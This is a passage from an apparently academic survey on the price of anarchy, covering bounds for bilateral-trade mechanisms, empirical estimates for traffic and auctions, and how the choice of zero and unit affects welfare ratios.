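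A simple procedure can reach this second best. Both sides write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, a seller with value s writes 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value b writes 2b/3 + 1/12. But Babaioff, Dobzinski and Kupfer point out in *A Note on the Gains from Trade of the Random-Offerer Mechanism* (2021) that such games may have a continuum of equilibria, some with no efficiency at all. For most distributions, the second-best mechanism is also complicated and hard to compute.

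### Tossing a coin for the right to name the price

In the random-proposer mechanism, a coin toss selects one side to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the other side accepts or refuses. With uniform values between 0 and 1, a seller with value s asks for the price halfway between s and 1, and a buyer with value b offers b/2. The gains from trade are 75 per cent of the first best and 89 per cent of the second best.

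For all independent distributions, the mechanism achieves at least half of the second-best gains from trade. Babaioff and colleagues credit the short proof to Ilya Segal. A proposer who chooses the best take-it-or-leave-it offer does at least as well as under any other voluntary mechanism, so the gains from trade are at least the proposer's payoff in the second best. Since each side proposes half the time, the expected gains are at least half the sum of the seller's and buyer's second-best payoffs, and that sum equals the second-best gains.

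The random-proposer mechanism's guarantee of half the second best is tight. Suppose the seller's value is known to be 0, and the buyer's value is at least p with probability 1/p, for every p from 1 to 1,000. Every price in this range earns the seller 1 on average, and a tiny change in the probabilities would make her prefer 1,000. She would then sell once in a thousand times, for an average gain from trade of 1. If the buyer proposes, he offers 0 and always gets the item, so the average gain is 1 + ln 1,000, or about 7.9. This is the second best, and a fixed price of 0 would also achieve it. Choosing the proposer at random gives the average of 1 and 7.9, which is 56 per cent of the second best. If values go up to a million, the share is 53 per cent, and it approaches one half as the maximum value rises further.

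### A geometric proof of one quarter

Comparing random proposer with the first best is harder, because no feasible mechanism produces payoffs that sum to the first best. Hartline and Wang (2025), in *A Geometric Analysis of Gains from Trade*, give a short proof that random proposer achieves at least a quarter of the first best. As in the proofs for first-price auctions, they argue that the proposers' actual offers must earn them at least as much as simple offers they could have made.

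Fix the buyer's value v, and let x(p) be the probability that the seller would accept a price p. The area under the curve x(p) from 0 to v is the expected first-best gain from trade with this buyer. Let b be the price at which the seller is half as likely to accept as at v. A vertical line at b divides the area into a left part L and a right part R.

If the buyer proposes, he can offer b. His payoff is then (v − b)·x(b), the area of a rectangle as wide as R and half as high as R's highest point, so it is at least half the area of R.

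If the seller proposes the price, she can choose one at twice the rank of her own value. For example, if her value is at the 10th percentile of the seller's distribution, she asks for the price at the 20th. When this price is at most v, her profit is the horizontal distance between the curve x and a curve half as high. Averaged over her possible values, these profits cover at least the upper half of L, so her expected profit is at least L/2.

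Each side proposes half the time, so the expected gains are at least a quarter of L + R. The seller's imagined price depends only on her own rank, so she can use the same plan without knowing v. The proof needs independence here because, with correlated values, the acceptance curve would change with v.

Hartline and Wang get more out of the same picture by letting the seller multiply her rank by 1/λ, for some λ between 0 and 1. The area between the two curves is then 1 − λ of the first-best gain. Her profits cover all of it except the part where she asks for more than v. That part consists of missed gains v − c(q), where c(q) is the seller's value at rank q, for ranks between λ·x(v) and x(v). The buyer could have offered c(q) and earned q·(v − c(q)), so each missed gain is at most his best payoff divided by q. Adding these up gives

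(1 − λ) · first best ≤ seller's payoff as proposer + ln(1/λ) · buyer's payoff as proposer.

The same holds with the roles swapped. Together, the two inequalities guarantee a fraction (1 − λ)/(1 + ln(1/λ)) of the first best, which is about 0.318 for the best λ. Fei (2022) had already found this number by a different method in *Improved Approximation to First-Best Gains-from-Trade*.

### The record so far

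The table shows how researchers have narrowed the range for random proposer's worst-case share of the first best.

| Date | Always at least | In some cases at most |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 0.121 | 0.495 |
| May 2022 | 0.3178 | 0.495 |
| March 2026 | 0.3178 | 0.482 |
| July 2026 | 0.3183 | 0.460 |
| September 2026 | 0.368 | 0.460 |
| October 2026 | 0.368 | 0.437 |

Yuan Deng and colleagues proved the first constant lower bound, 0.121. *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Jo, July 2026) improved the upper bound and raised the lower bound to 1/π. *The Power of Simple Mechanisms* (Bei, Wu and Zhou, 2026) proved the current lower bound of 1/e. Its proof randomises the imagined offers by drawing a random h between 0 and 1, then multiplying the buyer's ranks by e^(−h) and the seller's by e^(−(1−h)), so that the product of the two factors is always 1/e. With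 a suitable mix of buyer and seller offers, the proposer's expected profit is then exactly 1/e of the first best.

This proof ignores the responder's gains. For some distributions the proposers' profits come arbitrarily close to 1/e of the first best, so any better bound must also count the responder's gains. Bei and colleagues show that 1/e is exact for a generalised version of the mechanism in markets with many traders and restrictions on which trades can happen together. For one buyer and one seller, the exact ratio is still unknown.

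The upper limits come from distributions in which most of the gains depend on rare, extreme values. In the example by Babaioff, Dobzinski and Kupfer, the buyer's value is at least p with probability 1/p for most prices up to 1,000, and the seller's distribution is the mirror image. A seller who proposes the price never asks for less than 999, and a buyer who proposes it never offers more than 1, so two traders with middling values never trade. In March 2026, another team found a worse case with an AI-guided evolutionary search. Shang and Chen then lowered the limit to its present 0.437 by repeatedly nesting scaled-down copies of a seller distribution inside one another, so that the losses at different scales add up (*An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade*, 2026).

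### How far the second best falls short

A mechanism tailored to the distributions can do better. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the second best always achieves at least half of the first-best gains, and that no higher fraction can be guaranteed. Earlier work had only placed the worst case between 0.317 and 0.736. Combined with Segal's argument, the result gives another proof that random proposer achieves at least a quarter of the first-best gains.

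In their proof, Liu and colleagues multiply the mechanism's budget surplus by a weight and add the result to the gains from trade. For every such weight, they build a trading rule by going through the buyer's possible values from low to high. At each value, the rule keeps the trades it already allows and adds trades with the lowest-value sellers until that buyer's contribution matches half of the first best. Each added trade makes the later steps harder, because higher-value buyers could pretend to have this value and so must get a better deal. Most of the proof shows that the construction never gets stuck. They assume a shortest case in which it does and derive an even shorter one, which is a contradiction.

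In their tight example, both values lie between 0 and 1, but the buyer's is nearly always close to 0 and the seller's close to 1. The chance that the buyer's value exceeds b falls roughly in proportion to b^(−k), and the seller's distribution is again the mirror image. As high buyer values and low seller values become ever rarer, the second best approaches 64 per cent of the first best for k = 1/2, 54 per cent for k = 3/4 and 51 per cent for k = 0.9. (Oddly, for k exactly 1 it approaches 100 per cent.)

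Only a trade between a buyer with value 1 and a seller with value 0 adds to the mechanism's budget. The best mechanism spends this money on other trades in which the buyer has value 1 or the seller has value 0, but there is not enough for all of them. A seller with value 0 therefore trades only with buyers above a cutoff, which is about 0.001 for k = 0.9. A buyer and seller who both have intermediate values never trade, but their share of the possible gains approaches zero as k approaches 1. Nearly all of the lost half then comes from trades that the cutoffs rule out.

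### Why no fixed price is enough

An even simpler mechanism posts a price p and lets the two sides trade if both agree. If they do, the buyer gains b − p and the seller gains p − s. By independence, the expected gains are

Pr(seller accepts) · E[(b − p)⁺] + Pr(buyer accepts) · E[(p − s)⁺],

where the plus sign means that negative amounts count as zero. The first-best gain is never more than (b − p)⁺ + (p − s)⁺, so the price secures at least the smaller of the two acceptance probabilities. If the seller's median value is below the buyer's, any price between the medians therefore secures half of the first best, as Preston McAfee showed in 2008.

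If worthwhile trades are rare, even the best price may do badly. Suppose values are whole numbers from 0 to 100. The buyer's value is at least k with probability 2^(−k), and the seller's is at most k with probability 2^(−(100−k)). At every whole-number price k, both accept with the same probability, 2^(−100), because a higher price attracts sellers as fast as it deters buyers. The possible gains are spread evenly over the range, and a single price captures only those near it. The best price secures less than 4 per cent of the first best, and with values up to n it secures less than a fraction 4/n. Random proposer secures at least 75 per cent here, because the proposer sets a price based on her own value. A seller with value 40, for instance, asks for 41 or 42.

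*Fixed Price Approximability of the Optimal Gain From Trade* (2017) shows that the loss can be this severe only if trade is very rarely worthwhile. If trade is worthwhile with probability r, the best fixed price loses at most a factor of order log(1/r), though the constants are large enough that the proven factor is about 20 at r = 0.05.

Fixed prices, possibly chosen at random, are essentially the only voluntary mechanisms in which the seller receives everything the buyer pays and honesty is best for each side whatever the other reports. In *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*, Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026) studied mechanisms that may destroy part of the buyer's payment. For some distributions of values, burning money makes both traders better off by an arbitrarily large factor, because the mechanism no longer has to show both sides the same price. But even these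 mechanisms cannot guarantee any constant fraction of the first best.

### Asking for values without knowing the distribution

The mechanisms described so far that ask traders for their values can be tailored to the distributions of those values. A platform that handles millions of different items would rather use one set of rules for all of them. Hartline shows that if the rules ask only for the traders' values, and honest reporting must be an equilibrium for every distribution, no single set of rules can guarantee any positive fraction of the gains from trade.

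The proof resembles the argument about the doubled gain. The rules must also work when each side is certain of the other's value, so honesty has to be best for every single pair of values. Let ρ be the lowest probability with which the mechanism carries out any worthwhile trade, and suppose it occurs when the seller's value is 4 and the buyer's is 10. The buyer could claim a value just above 4. He would still trade with probability at least ρ and would pay hardly more than 4 per trade, so his honest payoff must be at least 6ρ. By the same reasoning, the seller must also get at least 6ρ. Together they need 12ρ, but this pair's trade creates only 6ρ, so ρ must be zero. (If no pair attains the lowest probability, a pair close to it gives the same result.)

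Random proposer avoids this problem because traders never report their values. They choose their offers using what they know about each other, so the designer doesn't need to know anything. Economists usually consider only mechanisms in which traders report their values, since such a mechanism can simulate any equilibrium by taking honest reports and playing the traders' strategies for them. But the simulation requires knowing the distribution of values, because the strategies depend on it. Hartline calls the resulting loss the revelation gap. In bilateral trade, random proposer guarantees at least half of the second best, while mechanisms that use only reported values guarantee no positive fraction of it. eBay similarly lets sellers set their own terms and takes a percentage.

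The guarantee assumes that the proposer knows the distribution of the other side's values. A designer could also ask both traders to report the distribution and cross-check their answers. In theory this can come close to the second best, but Hartline treats such results as a sign that the model is too permissive.

### What changes with many traders

When many people trade the same good, a mechanism that gives them no reason to lie about their values can still capture most of the gains from trade. Suppose four buyers value an item at 10, 9, 7 and 4, and four sellers value theirs at 1, 3, 6 and 8. Matching the highest buyer with the lowest seller, and so on, gives three worthwhile trades with gains of 9, 6 and 1. In its simplest form, McAfee's 1992 trade-reduction mechanism cancels the least valuable of these trades and uses that buyer's and seller's values as prices. The remaining two buyers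 pay 7 each, the remaining two sellers receive 6 each, and whoever runs the market keeps the difference. The mechanism is truthful, meaning that no trader can gain by misreporting, because the prices come from traders who are left out.

If there are k worthwhile trades, the cancelled one accounts for at most 1/k of the total gain, so the mechanism achieves at least 1 − 1/k of the first best. It needs no information about how values are distributed. In the example, the guarantee is 67 per cent, but the mechanism achieves 15 out of 16, or 94 per cent. With a hundred worthwhile trades, the guarantee is 99 per cent.

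Trade reduction guarantees none of the gains when only one trade is worthwhile, because it cancels that trade. A mechanism from 2018 combines trade reduction with one-sided offers. According to *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026), it secures a constant fraction of the second best in markets of any size and nearly all of the first best in large ones. The paper also extends the tight bound of one half from bilateral trade to matching markets.

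## How close do real systems come to the worst case?

Most estimates for real systems are well below the worst case. For road networks, published estimates of the average ratio of actual to optimal travel time range from about 1.005 to 1.5, while the worst-case bound is 2.15 under the delays that planners usually assume. In simulations of a US spectrum auction, the loss was about 5 per cent above the minimum. All these numbers depend on models, some of them unreliable, because nobody can observe the optimum directly.

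### Real maps with invented traffic

In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007) calculated the ratio for the main roads of Boston, New York and London. Their Boston network has 88 junctions and 246 one-way road segments, with lengths and lane counts from Google Maps. They assumed one speed limit everywhere, a capacity of about 2,000 vehicles per lane per hour, and delays that rise with the tenth power of traffic. They computed the equilibrium and the optimum for varying amounts of traffic from Harvard Square to Boston Common. The ratio peaked at 1.30, with 10,000 vehicles per hour. For one trip in New York it peaked at 1.28, and for one in London at 1.24. The worst-case ratio for delays of degree 10 is about 3.5.

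These figures are the highest across all traffic volumes, and they assume that everyone on the road is making the same trip. Even so, Braess's paradox can occur on a real street map. In Boston, at the volume with the highest ratio, closing any one of six street segments would have made the trip faster in equilibrium.

*The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games as a Function of the Demand* (2019) reports a similar pattern in all three cities. The ratio is 1 in light traffic, fluctuates at intermediate volumes, and returns to 1 in heavy traffic. In *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017), Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues found the same pattern in a standard test model of Sioux Falls, with trips between 528 pairs of places and delay functions mostly of degree 4. The ratio there is exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips per hour. At the median volume of 360,000 it is about 1.005, so perfect coordination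 would save about half a per cent of total travel time.

### Why the ratio falls in light and heavy traffic

For delays of the form ax + b, the optimum minimises the sum of ax² + bx over all roads, while the equilibrium minimises the sum of ½ax² + bx. In very light traffic the first term hardly matters, so both sums have nearly the same minimum. In very heavy traffic the second term hardly matters, and halving the first does not change where the minimum is. As Youn and colleagues point out, the ratio can therefore be high only at traffic levels in between, where ax and b are of similar size.

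Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues proved that in every network with polynomial delays, the ratio tends to 1 as traffic becomes very light or very heavy, provided each pair of places keeps its share of total traffic. If every pair has a single fastest route when the roads are empty, the ratio is exactly 1 in sufficiently light traffic, because everyone takes that route in both the equilibrium and the optimum. With other delay functions, the ratio may not tend to 1. They give an example with three parallel roads, two of which have delays that keep oscillating around a power of x, such as x²·(1 + ½ sin(log x)). In this example, the ratio exceeds 1 by at least a fixed amount at every volume of traffic.

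In heavy traffic, the ratio can be close to 1 even when selfish routing wastes as much time as it does in lighter traffic. In Pigou's network with r units of traffic, where r is at least 1, the equilibrium total is r hours and the optimal total is r − 1/4. The ratio is 4/3 at r = 1 but only 1.026 at r = 10. If one unit stands for 1,000 drivers, selfish routing wastes 250 hours in both cases. The ratio falls because each additional driver adds an hour on the wide road to both totals.

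### Recorded trips in Singapore

Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, compared the morning trips to school of thousands of students in Singapore with travel times from Google Directions. The students carried sensors that logged their position every 13 seconds for up to four days. Their total recorded travel time was 1.22 times Google's total for light traffic and 1.11 times its total for heavy traffic.

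The lower figure is a poor measure of how much time coordination could save, because a directions service looks for the fastest route given what everyone else is doing. In the equilibrium of Pigou's network, it would report one hour, the same time drivers take, so the ratio would be 1 instead of 4/3. A figure of 1.11 therefore mostly reflects trips that took longer than the fastest available route, for whatever reason.

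The revised version of *Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) uses as its benchmark only the time each trip would take on empty roads, without waiting at stops. No planner could beat this benchmark, so the ratio of 1.34 is an upper limit on the price of anarchy, at least for these trips. On the five days with the most data, the ratio ranged from 1.23 to 1.37. The overall figure combines a ratio of 1.18 for public transport, which accounts for about three quarters of the benchmark time, with one of 1.86 for cars. The theorems are about drivers who choose routes, so the figure for cars is the relevant one, and it is not especially reassuring.

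The data also allow a rough test of whether traffic is in equilibrium. About 94 per cent of students who always used the same means of transport took the same route every day. Monnot and colleagues then compared neighbours who left for the same school at about the same time by the same kind of transport. Those who were not the fastest in their group took on average 6 minutes longer than the fastest, which is a lot for trips that average 29 minutes. Students seem to have settled into regular routes, though not always the fastest ones. The sample is limited to school trips, and few schools are in the city centre, where many people work.

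Even small differences in the ratio matter in a city of this size. The average trip would take 21 minutes on empty roads, and Monnot and colleagues count 2.6 million workers and students. If all of them commute, each increase of 0.01 in the ratio adds about 9,000 hours to their total travel time each day.

### How the time on empty roads limits the loss

The time that trips would take on empty roads also gives a better bound. In the geometric proof of the 4/3 theorem, a small rectangle measures the error from freezing travel times. This error can only come from the part of the travel time that congestion adds. If the time on empty roads is at least a share η of the time in equilibrium, Correa and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is at most

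1 / (1 − (1 − η)·β),

where β is the largest share of the big rectangle that the small one can cover. For delays of degree 4, β is about 0.535. If rush-hour trips take 1.75 times as long as on empty roads, η is 1/1.75, or 0.57, and the bound is 1/(1 − 0.43 · 0.535) = 1.30.

| Travel time relative to empty roads | Bound for delays of degree 4 |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.12 |
| 1.48 | 1.21 |
| 1.75 | 1.30 |
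| 3 | 1.55 |
| No limit | 2.15 |

Correa and colleagues cite 2005 figures of 1.48 on average for very large urban areas in the United States and 1.75 for Los Angeles, the most congested city. They also mention a computational study of several realistic networks in which the highest ratio was 1.15.

The theorem requires the condition to hold on every road, but its proof adds up the errors, so it is enough for the condition to hold for total travel time. The bound can therefore be applied to the Singapore car trips. If those trips are representative, traffic is close to equilibrium, and delays rise no faster than the fourth power of traffic volume, then a factor of 1.86 implies a price of anarchy of at most about 1.33.

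### A higher estimate from eastern Massachusetts

Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, arrived at a higher number. They inferred how many vehicles were on each road from the road's capacity and from average speeds for every minute of 2012, using data on more than 13,000 road segments in eastern Massachusetts. They assumed that this traffic was an equilibrium, estimated the delay function and numbers of trips that best explained it, and used the resulting model to compute the optimum. For the evening rush hours of April 2012, the ratio averaged about 1.5 in each of three overlapping highway networks. In one of them, daily values ranged from close to 1 to above 2.2.

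An average of 1.5 would mean that coordination could save a third of all travel time. The bound of Correa and colleagues implies that, with delays of degree 4, a ratio of 1.5 is possible only if trips take at least 2.65 times as long as on empty roads. Steeper delays would lower this minimum, but never below 1.5 times. So either these highways were much more congested than roads in a typical large American city, or delays rose very steeply, or the estimate is too high.

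There are reasons to suspect the last of these. The numerator uses the inferred traffic, while the optimum is computed for only the estimated trips. If the estimate misses some trips, the optimum comes out too low and the ratio too high. The daily ratios in two of the networks showed no obvious correlation, even though one network is part of the other. And on a Sunday when hardly any road was congested, the model still showed savings from rerouting, more consistently across the region than on a weekday. Drivers on uncongested roads barely delay each other, so those savings probably come from errors in the data or the model. Zhang and colleagues stress that their results are only estimates and name the conversion of speeds into traffic volumes as one source of error.

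### Computing a guarantee from bids

In auctions, the optimum depends on bidders' private values. Economists can infer these values from the bids in a first-price auction, but they need to know how steeply the probability of winning rises with the bid, which is hard to estimate. In *Efficiency Guarantees from Data* (2015), Hoy, Nekipelov and Syrgkanis showed how to compute a welfare guarantee without estimating any values.

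They start from the proof that first-price auctions achieve at least 63 per cent of the optimum. That proof allows for the possibility that the competition a bidder faces is as large as the auction's revenue. In actual bids it may be smaller. For each bidder, take the average of her critical bid, the lowest bid that would have won. Let k be the largest of these averages divided by average revenue. If bidders' values are independent, every equilibrium that could have produced the bids achieves at least

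(1 − e^(−k)) / k

of the optimal welfare. For k = 1 this is the familiar 63 per cent, and it rises as k falls.

The proof adapts the random bid to the data. A bidder with value v could bid a random amount z between 0 and (1 − e^(−k))·v, with density 1/(k(v − z)). Her expected payoff from this bid, plus 1/k times her average critical bid, is at least v·(1 − e^(−k))/k. Her equilibrium payoff is at least as high as her expected payoff from the random bid, so it satisfies the same inequality. The proof then weights each bidder's inequality by how often she should win and adds them up. The weighted critical bids total at most k times revenue, so dividing them by k gives at most the revenue. Payoffs and revenue add up to welfare, which gives the guarantee.

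This is still a lower limit on actual welfare, not an estimate of it. For example, two bidders might have values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and each bid half their value. A rival's bid then averages 1/4 and revenue averages 1/3, so k is 3/4 and the guarantee is 70 per cent, even though the auction is fully efficient.

The approach extends to search advertising, where advertisers bid for positions on a results page and pay per click. Hoy and colleagues took one week of Bing auctions for each of eleven search phrases and simulated what every advertiser would have received and paid with any other bid. The guarantee was between 78 and 83 per cent for nine phrases, and 51 and 32 per cent for the other two. Hoy and colleagues put the average at about 80 per cent, but the plain mean of their eleven figures is 73 per cent and the median is 79. The worst-case theorem for this type of auction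 guarantees only about 34 per cent, and only if the search engine ranks advertisers by bid times click probability. Bing used other scores, for which no positive worst-case guarantee exists.

A low guarantee may reflect a real loss or just a weak bound, and it is impossible to tell which from the bids alone. The method also assumes that bidders were in equilibrium during that week. But its error falls faster as the data grows. A hundred times as much data reduces the error about tenfold, compared with less than fivefold when one estimates bidders' values first.

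In search advertising, typical cases can be far from the worst one. *Simple Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Rich Advertising Auctions* (2022) tests a simple allocation rule on data from a large search engine. The rule achieved 40 per cent of the optimum in the worst instance but averaged 97 per cent.

### The US spectrum auction

In 2016–17, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bought broadcasting rights from television stations for about $10 billion and sold licences for wireless internet for $19.8 billion. The remaining stations had to fit into fewer channels without interfering with each other. Finding the most valuable set of stations that fits is too hard to compute exactly for the whole country.

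The FCC offered to buy each station at a price that fell each round. A station that refused an offer stayed on air and was guaranteed a channel. Once a station could no longer be given a channel alongside those that had refused, its price stopped falling and the FCC bought it. If all stations get the same offers, this is a greedy algorithm, because the most valuable stations refuse first and so get channels first.

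In *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum*, Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2017) simulated the auction for 218 stations in and around New York, a region small enough for them to compute the optimum. They drew the stations' values from an existing statistical model and assumed honest bidding. On average, the stations that went off air were worth 5 per cent more than the least valuable set that would have freed the same channels. The FCC actually offered less to stations that reached fewer people or interfered less with others. This raised the loss by about another 2 per cent but cut payments to the stations by almost a third.

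The software mattered more than the auction format. Before each offer, a program had to check whether the station could still fit into the remaining channels. If the program ran out of time, the auction treated the station as not fitting. With a crude program in place of the FCC's, the stations taken off air were worth 1.42 times as much. *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (2017) reports a factor of 2.85 in nationwide simulations, an additional loss of about 2 billion dollars.

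The figure of 5 per cent takes the number of channels to clear as given. In reality, the FCC set an ambitious target and lowered it when the mobile companies' bids did not cover the cost. *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives* (2024) includes this step in a more detailed simulation. Newman and colleagues found that the procedure increased the value lost by 5 to 26 per cent compared with an auction that started with the final target. They also found that making lower offers to stations with small audiences saved money under the older model of values but slightly raised costs under a new one based on actual bids. Honest bidding is a reasonable assumption for owners of one station that can only stay on air or leave it. Owners of several stations may gain by withholding some of them, which the simulations leave out.

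### When markets are large

A bidder who can hardly affect the price has little to gain from misstating her demand, so many auctions become more efficient as they grow. *The Price of Anarchy in Large Games* (2015) proves this for auctions that sell many copies of several goods, with one uniform price for each good. As these auctions grow, their outcomes approach full efficiency even if the goods are complements, whereas the worst-case guarantee for small ones is at best of order 1/√m for m goods. *Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency* (Cole and Tao, 2015) proves a similar result for markets where higher prices for some goods never reduce demand for others and the number of copies is somewhat uncertain.

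The uncertainty is necessary because size alone does not rule out the overbidding equilibria of second-price auctions. Suppose 1,000 tickets are for sale and every winner pays the highest losing bid. If 1,000 people who value a ticket at 1 each bid 100, and 1,000 people who value it at 100 each bid 0, nobody gains by changing her bid, and welfare is 1 per cent of the optimum. But if only 999 tickets were available, one bid of 100 would lose and every winner would pay 100. Any chance of this makes each person in the first group better off bidding 1.

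A large number of participants removes at most the loss that comes from incentives. *The Price of Anarchy in Large Games* also covers greedy auctions for bundles of goods. In large markets with uncertain supply, the guarantee for these auctions converges to the ratio that the greedy algorithm achieves with honest bidders. Large numbers help even less on roads. As each driver's share of the traffic shrinks, congestion games approach the model in which each driver's effect is negligible, so the bound for affine delays falls from 5/2 only to 4/3.

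## Which zero and which unit give the ratio a meaning?

A ratio such as 4/3 or one half has a clear meaning only if zero stands for a real situation, such as no trade, and if one person's units can sensibly be added to another's. Minutes and money often come close to meeting both conditions. Utility in general meets neither, because people's preferences do not determine its zero or its unit. Two recent proposals address this problem. One multiplies people's gains instead of adding them, and the other measures losses on a scale that comes from the situation.

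### Where counting starts

Suppose drivers reach Pigou's two roads only after nine hours on an empty motorway. They all still take the narrow road, and a dispatcher could still save them 15 minutes on average. But the average trip now takes 10 hours in equilibrium and 9.75 hours in the optimum, so the price of anarchy falls from 1.33 to about 1.03. A longer motorway would bring the ratio arbitrarily close to 1 without changing anyone's route. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a shared access road of this kind to argue that a measure of inefficiency should not depend on whether the model includes that road.

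Trade has the same problem. Suppose a seller values a painting at 100 and a buyer values it at 110. If they don't trade, total welfare is 100, about 91 per cent of the highest possible, but they miss the entire gain of 10 that trade would have created. A rule that banned all trade would therefore look quite good here if measured by total welfare.

### What preferences determine

Economists usually derive utility from choices between lotteries, following John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If someone is indifferent between tea for certain and a coin toss between coffee and water, tea lies exactly halfway between the other two on her utility scale. Her choices determine only such relative positions, so water, tea and coffee could have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, or of 50, 80 and 110. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10, since the ratio changes when both are converted to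 Fahrenheit.

Equilibria depend only on these choices, so we can add a constant to one player's payoffs, or multiply all of that player's payoffs by a positive number, without changing what anybody does. Adding a constant shifts the total by the same amount in every outcome, so the best outcome stays the best, but ratios between totals change. Multiplying one player's payoffs can also change which outcome is best.

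In one Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. In equilibrium both defect, for a total of 4 out of a possible 6, or 67 per cent. If player 1's payoffs are measured in units a third as large, her numbers triple. Both players still defect, for a total of 6 + 2 = 8, but the highest total is now 13, when player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates. The ratio falls to 62 per cent, and mutual cooperation no longer counts as optimal. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) uses these ratios to show how far the result depends on an arbitrary unit.

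Economists have long worried about the unit, but much less about the zero. Gonczarowski and Segev quote a 1957 textbook by Luce and Raiffa, who thought the arbitrary zero was of no real concern in applications of utility theory. That is true for ranking outcomes, but the zero matters when we divide by the optimum.

### Shifting costs downwards

Adding a constant to all costs brings the ratio closer to 1, and subtracting a constant raises it. This is why the bound of 5/2 for congestion games with costs ax + b failed when the three laboratories' machines became 0.99 hours faster, which made b negative. Piliouras and colleagues argue that requiring b to be at least 0 excludes ordinary costs. In their example, a machine needs one second for its first task and two for each later one, because it must be set up again before each one. It takes 2x − 1 seconds for x tasks, which is positive and increases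 with x, but b is −1. If the laboratories' machines worked like this, with hours instead of seconds, the ratio would be 3.5.

The ratio can be made arbitrarily large with just two players, two machines and costs that rise very slowly. Suppose each machine costs ε² to a lone user and ε to each of two users, for some ε below 1/2. The players are in equilibrium when each chooses a machine by tossing a coin, and Piliouras and colleagues show that the ratio is then (1 + ε)/(2ε), which is 50.5 for ε = 1/100. If the costs are in hours, however, the two players together lose only about 36 seconds on average.

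Averaging the ratio over starting points does not remove its dependence on the choice of zero either. In the game where two firms each choose a technical standard, the average ratio was 1.26 when the good standard cost 1 and the bad one cost 2. Subtracting 0.99 from every cost changes neither how the firms learn nor how often they end up with the bad standard, but it raises the average ratio to about 27.

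The condition on b makes sense for a continuous flow of traffic, since the travel time on an empty road can't be negative. With indivisible players, it restricts the cost of a machine that has no users, which no player ever incurs. Piliouras and colleagues add that analysts often estimate costs by fitting curves to data, and the best fit may well have negative coefficients. An analyst would have to check the signs of all d + 1 coefficients of a polynomial of degree d before applying the classical bounds.

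### The status quo as zero

Hartline answers this criticism by arguing that the usual applications in mechanism design have a natural zero, the status quo. The status quo is no allocation when measuring welfare in an auction, no revenue when measuring a seller's income, and no trade in the case of a buyer and a seller.

The reply is convincing for bilateral trade. Either side can walk away, so if the mechanism fails, no trade takes place, and the gains from trade are exactly what the mechanism adds. The right figure in the painting example is therefore 0 per cent. But this depends on who owns the painting. If a museum were giving it away and the same two people wanted it, zero would mean that nobody got it, and giving it to the one who values it less would secure 91 per cent, although the loss would still be 10.

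Hartline also compares the ratio to the commission that eBay or an estate agent charges, which is a percentage of the sale price. This comparison sets the zero at no revenue, which is not always the seller's status quo. If the owner of the painting sold it for 110 and paid a 10 per cent commission, she would pay 11 on a sale that gained her 10 before the commission.

Some applications have no usable status quo. A school system has to place every child, and an election has to produce a winner. Drivers can stay at home, but a ratio of travel times sets zero at a trip that takes no time. Shilov and colleagues propose measuring each traveller's saving relative to a reservation cost, the cost at which she would give up the trip. Suppose Pigou's drivers would stay at home if the trip took more than 2 hours. They save 1 hour each in equilibrium and 1.25 hours on average in the optimum, so the equilibrium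 achieves 80 per cent of the optimal saving. If the model includes the nine hours on the motorway, the limit rises to 11 hours, but the savings and the ratio stay the same.

This removes the effect of the access road, but makes the ratio depend on a number that is hard to observe. Raising the limit from 2 hours to 10 raises the ratio to 97 per cent for the same equilibrium, and a high enough limit makes almost any equilibrium look efficient by this measure. Shilov and colleagues assume large reservation costs in their study of Zurich because they consider travellers with no convenient alternative.

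### Multiplying gains instead of adding them

A status quo gives each person a zero but doesn't give them a common unit. In an auction, money can serve as one, if we accept that a euro counts the same for a rich bidder as for a poor one. Without a common unit, only proportions are meaningful, such as a switch doubling somebody's gain. Shilov and colleagues therefore measure welfare by the product of everyone's gains over a baseline outcome, which economists call Nash welfare after John Nash's theory of bargaining. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a baseline of 0, the equilibrium product is 2 · 2 = 4 and the highest is 3 · 3 = 9. Tripling player 1's payoffs triples both products, so the ratio stays at 4/9.

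In general, let πᵢ(s) be player i's gain in outcome s, and let pᵢ be her weight, with all weights adding up to 1. Nash welfare is

W(s) = product of πᵢ(s)^pᵢ.

With equal weights this is the geometric mean of the gains. Ordinary smoothness adds up payoffs and so depends on the units. Shilov and colleagues replace it with a multiplicative version. For some Λ ≥ 1 and some λ above 0 and at most 1, every two outcomes s and s∗ must satisfy

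product of πᵢ(s∗ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)^pᵢ ≥ (1/Λ) · W(s∗)^λ · W(s)^(1−λ).

If s is a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by switching alone to s∗ᵢ, so the left side is at most W(s). Dividing by W(s)^(1−λ) and taking the λ-th root shows that W(s) is at least Λ^(−1/λ) times the optimum. For λ = 1, the guarantee of 1/Λ extends to coarse correlated equilibria if we average each player's gain before multiplying.

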